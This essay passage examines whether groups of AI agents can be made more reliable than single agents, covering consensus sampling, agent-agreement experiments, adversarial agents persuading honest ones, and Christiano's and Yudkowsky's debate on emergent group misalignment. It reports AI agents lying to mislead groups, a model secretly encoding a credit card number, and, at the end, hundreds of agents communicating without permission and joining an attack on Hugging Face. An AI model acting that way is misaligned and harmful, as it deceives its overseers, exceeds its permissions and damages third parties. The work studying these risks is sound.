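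A designer can also measure joint failures instead of assuming that they are independent. If two agents each fail 1% of the time and we know nothing else about them, they might fail together anywhere from never to 1% of the time. Bhardwaj and colleagues record how often agents fail in various combinations, then calculate the lowest reliability consistent with those records. For one chain of four agents, using 14 such measurements instead of 10 raised the reliability they could guarantee from 24.6% to 41.2%. The method works only for failures common enough to observe, because confirming a rate below one in a billion would take billions of trials, as it would for a single agent.

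## Whether sound agents can agree and keep the group aligned

If failures are independent, a group of three rarely contains more than one bad agent. The two sound agents still have to agree on a good action, and Christiano gave a small example in which they can't.

### Ninety-nine good answers and one bad one

If a question has 100 possible answers, 99 good and one bad, and each agent picks one at random, each agent fails 1% of the time. If the agents with good answers can't agree on one, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the rest. Three agents will return three different answers about 97% of the time. Asking more agents doesn't help, because among 10,000 agents each answer gets about 100 votes, and the bad one is as likely as any other to get the most. The error stays at 1% whatever rule the group uses to pick an answer.

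Small language models often fail to agree even when every option is acceptable. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) gave each agent in a group a number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on any one of those numbers within 50 rounds. The agents had no preference among the numbers and none was adversarial, yet only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. Groups of sixteen did worse than groups of four. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller in 15.8%, so today's much stronger models would probably do better. When the experiment included adversarial agents, they did harm mostly by preventing agreement and rarely steered the group to a number of their own.

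A convention such as "take the lowest number" would have let the honest agents agree immediately, but a bad agent could then have won by naming zero. Sound agents therefore need some way to keep bad answers out, as well as a convention for settling on one answer.

### Consensus sampling

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a way to do this for a closely related problem, without having any model judge another's output. The method requires only that we can calculate each model's probability of producing a given output, which is possible for language models because they assign a probability to every word they generate.

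The designer has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm runs for up to R rounds, each with three steps:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it produce an output y.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models would have produced y.
3. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.

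If the algorithm has accepted nothing after R rounds, it abstains.

For example, suppose s = 2 and there are three models, two safe and one bad. The bad model always produces the same harmful output, which each safe model produces one time in a million. The average of the two smallest probabilities is one in a million and the average of all three is about a third, so the algorithm accepts this output about three times in a million. If each safe model gives an ordinary answer 10% of the time and the bad model never gives it, the two averages are 5% and 6.7%, and the algorithm accepts the answer 75% of the time.

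Call the probability that a model produces an unsafe output its risk. Kalai and colleagues prove that

risk of the algorithm ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models

This holds for any definition of "unsafe", and nobody has to write the definition down. The proof starts with a single round, where the chance of returning y is exactly the average of the s smallest probabilities the models assign to y. That can't be more than the average over the s safest models. Running R rounds multiplies the chance by at most R.

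The chance of abstaining depends on how much the models overlap. Let Z be the average of the s smallest probabilities for an output, summed over all possible outputs. Z is the chance that a round ends in acceptance, so the algorithm abstains with probability

(1 − Z)ᴿ

With Z = 0.3 and R = 10, it abstains 2.8% of the time.

Kalai and colleagues take the models as given, whereas Christiano draws his policies at random. Their theorem can be applied to his setting, though this is an inference and not a result they state. If three policies are drawn, s = 2, and good policies never produce a harmful output, then the two safest policies have no risk when at most one of the three is bad. The theorem bounds the group's risk by R times theirs, which is zero. The group can therefore fail only if at least two policies are bad, so its failure probability is at most 3ε² − 2ε³. This is Christiano's best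 case, and it doesn't require the good policies to recognise anything. The designer can also raise R to make abstention rarer, though this takes more computation.

The gain disappears if every policy carries the same 1% risk. The three sets of probabilities are then identical, so the algorithm accepts the first output it sees and fails 1% of the time. If a language model occasionally fails because of the randomness in how it picks words, its copies all have the same risk and consensus sampling doesn't help. It can help when the failure comes from training and the designer uses separately trained models.

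The method also doesn't get around Christiano's example. If each policy, once drawn, always gives one particular answer out of the hundred, then in 97% of draws the three answers all differ, Z is zero, and the algorithm abstains however many rounds it runs. Its overall failure rate falls to 0.03% or less, but 1% of the answers it does give are still bad. It also almost never answers, so it isn't the similarly capable agent Christiano asked for.

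Two good models will often overlap on a yes-or-no question or a chemical formula, but Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between ordinary language models may be exponentially small for long texts. They suggest training models to stay close to a small, less capable model that is unlikely to hide anything harmful, or letting larger models give the small model short hints.

Another experiment applied consensus sampling to three image sources, one of which secretly encoded a credit card number in every picture. Picking a source at random would leak the number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned such a picture in 30 prompts, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. But the two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the experiment didn't test the harder case of safe sources that overlap little.

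A December 2025 follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, removes abstention. If R rounds pass without an acceptance, the new algorithm shortlists the rejected outputs that came closest to acceptance and returns one of them. This adds a term to the risk bound, equal to (1 − Z)ᴿ times the risk of the outputs chosen this way. The proof assumes that most of the models are safe and treats the extra term as negligible.

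That is reasonable when Z is large. But if Z is 0.01 and R is 10, the algorithm resorts to rejected outputs 90% of the time, and the bound guarantees almost nothing about them. With three models, it returns whichever shortlisted output received the highest probability from any single model, and a bad model can assign its own output a probability of 1. Christiano's example also shows that no algorithm that always answers can always be safer than one agent. When good policies don't overlap, a designer has to accept either abstention or the original risk, unless the agents can reach agreement in some other way.

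### One bad agent in a discussion

Christiano's agents try to reach agreement by talking before they vote. The discussion lets the sound agents settle on a shared plan, but it also lets a bad agent communicate with the others.

Christiano noted that this is dangerous if the agents' abilities differ greatly. If the lottery yields a friendly human most of the time and a malicious superintelligence with probability ε, he thought the scheme would probably fail, because in a discussion with two humans the superintelligence would have far more influence than they would. Even if the humans could reject every bad proposal it made, it could steer them towards whichever of their own two proposals had a flaw they hadn't noticed.

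A bad agent can do only limited harm by tipping the choice. If each human's proposal has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing such a flaw, a bad agent that can see the flaws raises the chance of a flawed choice to about two in a thousand. It could do much more harm by influencing what the humans propose. Other agents of equal ability can at least counteract the tipping by favoring the better proposal, and copies produced in the same round of Christiano's plan should have similar abilities.

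Recent experiments suggest that a bad agent can mislead a group without being more capable than the other agents. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten agents, all running on the same model, discuss a factual question for sixteen rounds. After each round, they privately asked every agent for its answer. Without an adversary, 0.6% of the agents ended up with the false answer the researchers had chosen. When one agent kept asserting that answer, 44.8% of the others ended up giving it in private.

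Other honest agents hardly helped. On the same questions, an honest agent alone with the adversary adopted the false answer 45.6% of the time, compared with 39.3% in a group of ten, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. In the runs with three adversaries, agents that still gave the right answer in private openly rejected the false one in only 61.9% of their turns. A secret ballot wouldn't have solved this, because the agents' private answers were false much more often than their public statements were. A vote before the discussion would have worked far better, since almost no agents gave the false answer at the start.

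These results probably overstate the danger for Christiano's scheme. Most of the six models were small, and the honest agents weren't warned that anyone might be lying or told to check claims. But warnings can also keep honest agents from agreeing. In the number game, when all the Qwen3-14B agents were honest, telling them that some might be malicious lowered their rate of agreement from 75.4% to 59.1%.

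Agents can't always vote before a discussion, because each may know only part of what they need. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave each of five agents part of a story in which characters move an object from place to place, and asked where the object ended up. The agents never had a correct majority before they shared what they knew, but they had one in 72.5% of runs after an honest discussion. When an agent that had seen the last move lied about it, the rate among the other four fell to 14.2%. The models were GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5, which are more capable than those in the factual discussions, although the researchers limited or switched off their reasoning.

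The liar held important evidence, so the group might have failed only because that evidence was missing. To check this, the researchers ran a test with GPT-5.5 in which the liar left before the discussion began. When it left without giving evidence, the other four agents reached the right answer in 93 of 120 stories. When it made one false statement before leaving, they did so in only 37. The honest agents kept repeating the statement after the liar had gone.

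Adding three observers with no first-hand knowledge of the story, and letting them speak, cut wrong majorities by 90%. It also made correct majorities rarer, so the group mostly became uncertain instead of wrong, similar to when consensus sampling abstains.

This is a serious problem for the longer tasks Christiano had in mind, where agents must build a shared plan so that any of them can take over. To do that, they must believe some of what the others tell them.

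Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, offer a theory of when a correct minority can win a discussion between two possible answers. It uses three quantities:

- c is the chance that an agent who disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- a is the chance that an agent who does this also adopts the answer privately.
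- γ measures how much more often agents who reconsider after seeing dissent move towards the right answer than away from it.

A small correct minority grows if voiced dissent corrects more agents than conformity converts, that is, if (1 − c)γ > ca. Rearranging gives a critical value,

c* = γ / (γ + a)

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the right answer can spread as long as c, the rate at which agents hide their disagreement, is below about 55%. In experiments without any bad agents, telling models to answer honestly reduced c and made discussion more useful. But for models that reason before answering, c stayed above the critical value under every instruction, because they readily adopted the majority's answer.

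In Christiano's group of three, the theory applies once the bad agent has persuaded one of the sound agents, leaving the other outnumbered. Its optimistic case assumes that reconsidering usually leads towards the truth. If a bad agent argues so well that reconsidering is no better than a coin toss, γ and c* are both zero, and under the theory the remaining sound agent has no chance of persuading the others.

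The results are much better when agents can check one another's answers. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) had each agent score its neighbours' answers itself, discard some of those that scored worse than its own, and revise its answer using the rest. Each group had four stronger honest agents, two weaker ones and an adversary that always claimed full confidence. On 100 mathematics problems, the stronger agents' accuracy was about 80% at the start and 77% to 80% at the end, depending on which agents could communicate with each other. With an earlier method that trusted each agent's stated confidence, their accuracy fell to between 41% and 50%.

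This directly supports Christiano's hope that sound agents can recognise good proposals, at least for problems with a definite answer. But a harmful proposal that scored higher than the honest ones would still pass the filter, and plans are harder to check than arithmetic.

Checking also leaves the agents less time to think about the task itself. With n agents and T rounds of discussion, the method needs n(1 + 2T) calls to a model. Seven agents and three rounds need 49 calls, while a plain vote needs seven.

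### Groups that go wrong without a bad member

The failures discussed so far involve a bad member, but a group can also go wrong when every member means well. For example, the agents in *Paul's research agenda FAQ* counted every YouTube view three times.

Christiano described how a group of sound agents could become misaligned. Ideas and habits that spread well through the group will become more common, whether or not they serve the operator, and some could eventually act like powerful agents with their own goals. He thought that applying reliability and security amplification to whole groups would probably deal with this.

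A group could also start pursuing a harmful goal by accident. One member asks what the user wants and gets a description of the user's values. Another asks which action is best according to that description. Each question is harmless on its own, but together they lead the group to maximise a description that may be wrong, without checking with the user. Christiano said that good sense wouldn't be enough to prevent this. The human operator would have to understand which kinds of optimisation cause the problem, and he expected that to require theoretical progress.

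Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime researcher on AI risk, pressed a broader version of the objection in 2018. Christiano had described people who each work for a single day and pass messages to one another, with nobody understanding the whole task. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese produces Chinese answers by following rules. If a group of people who have only just learned algebra designs an advanced method for training neural networks, the understanding belongs to the group, not to any member. The members' good intentions then can't guide what the group does, because none of them can tell whether it is using the method for good or ill.

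Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming that a system made of aligned parts is aligned. In his view, misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures. He wanted to start with weak agents that contain no such pressures and combine them in ways that add none. He agreed that aligned agents could carry out misaligned optimisation, and that the plan would then face the original problem again. He thought the real disagreement was about how far intellectual work can be broken into small pieces, and hoped to settle it by experiment.

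The reply makes the plan consistent, but the designer still has to find combinations that add no harmful optimisation, and can't find them by voting. Three groups with the same instructions may all count the views three times and then outvote anyone who objects. Telling every agent the purpose of its task would help, since an agent that knew the aim was revenue could see that counting views three times is pointless. But this conflicts with Christiano's proposal for security amplification, which keeps agents safe by showing each of them only a small piece of the problem. When a reader later asked why so few people discussed that proposal, another replied that a bureaucracy of many well-behaved agents wouldn't necessarily behave well.

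Large groups of AI agents have since behaved badly outside planned experiments on group behaviour. In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents that were communicating without permission joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It's unclear from these numbers whether the agents talked one another into the attack or most were willing to join as soon as they learned it was possible. To find out, researchers would have to give similar agents the same opportunity without any messages from the others. If most still joined, keeping the agents apart before a vote wouldn't have made the majority any safer.
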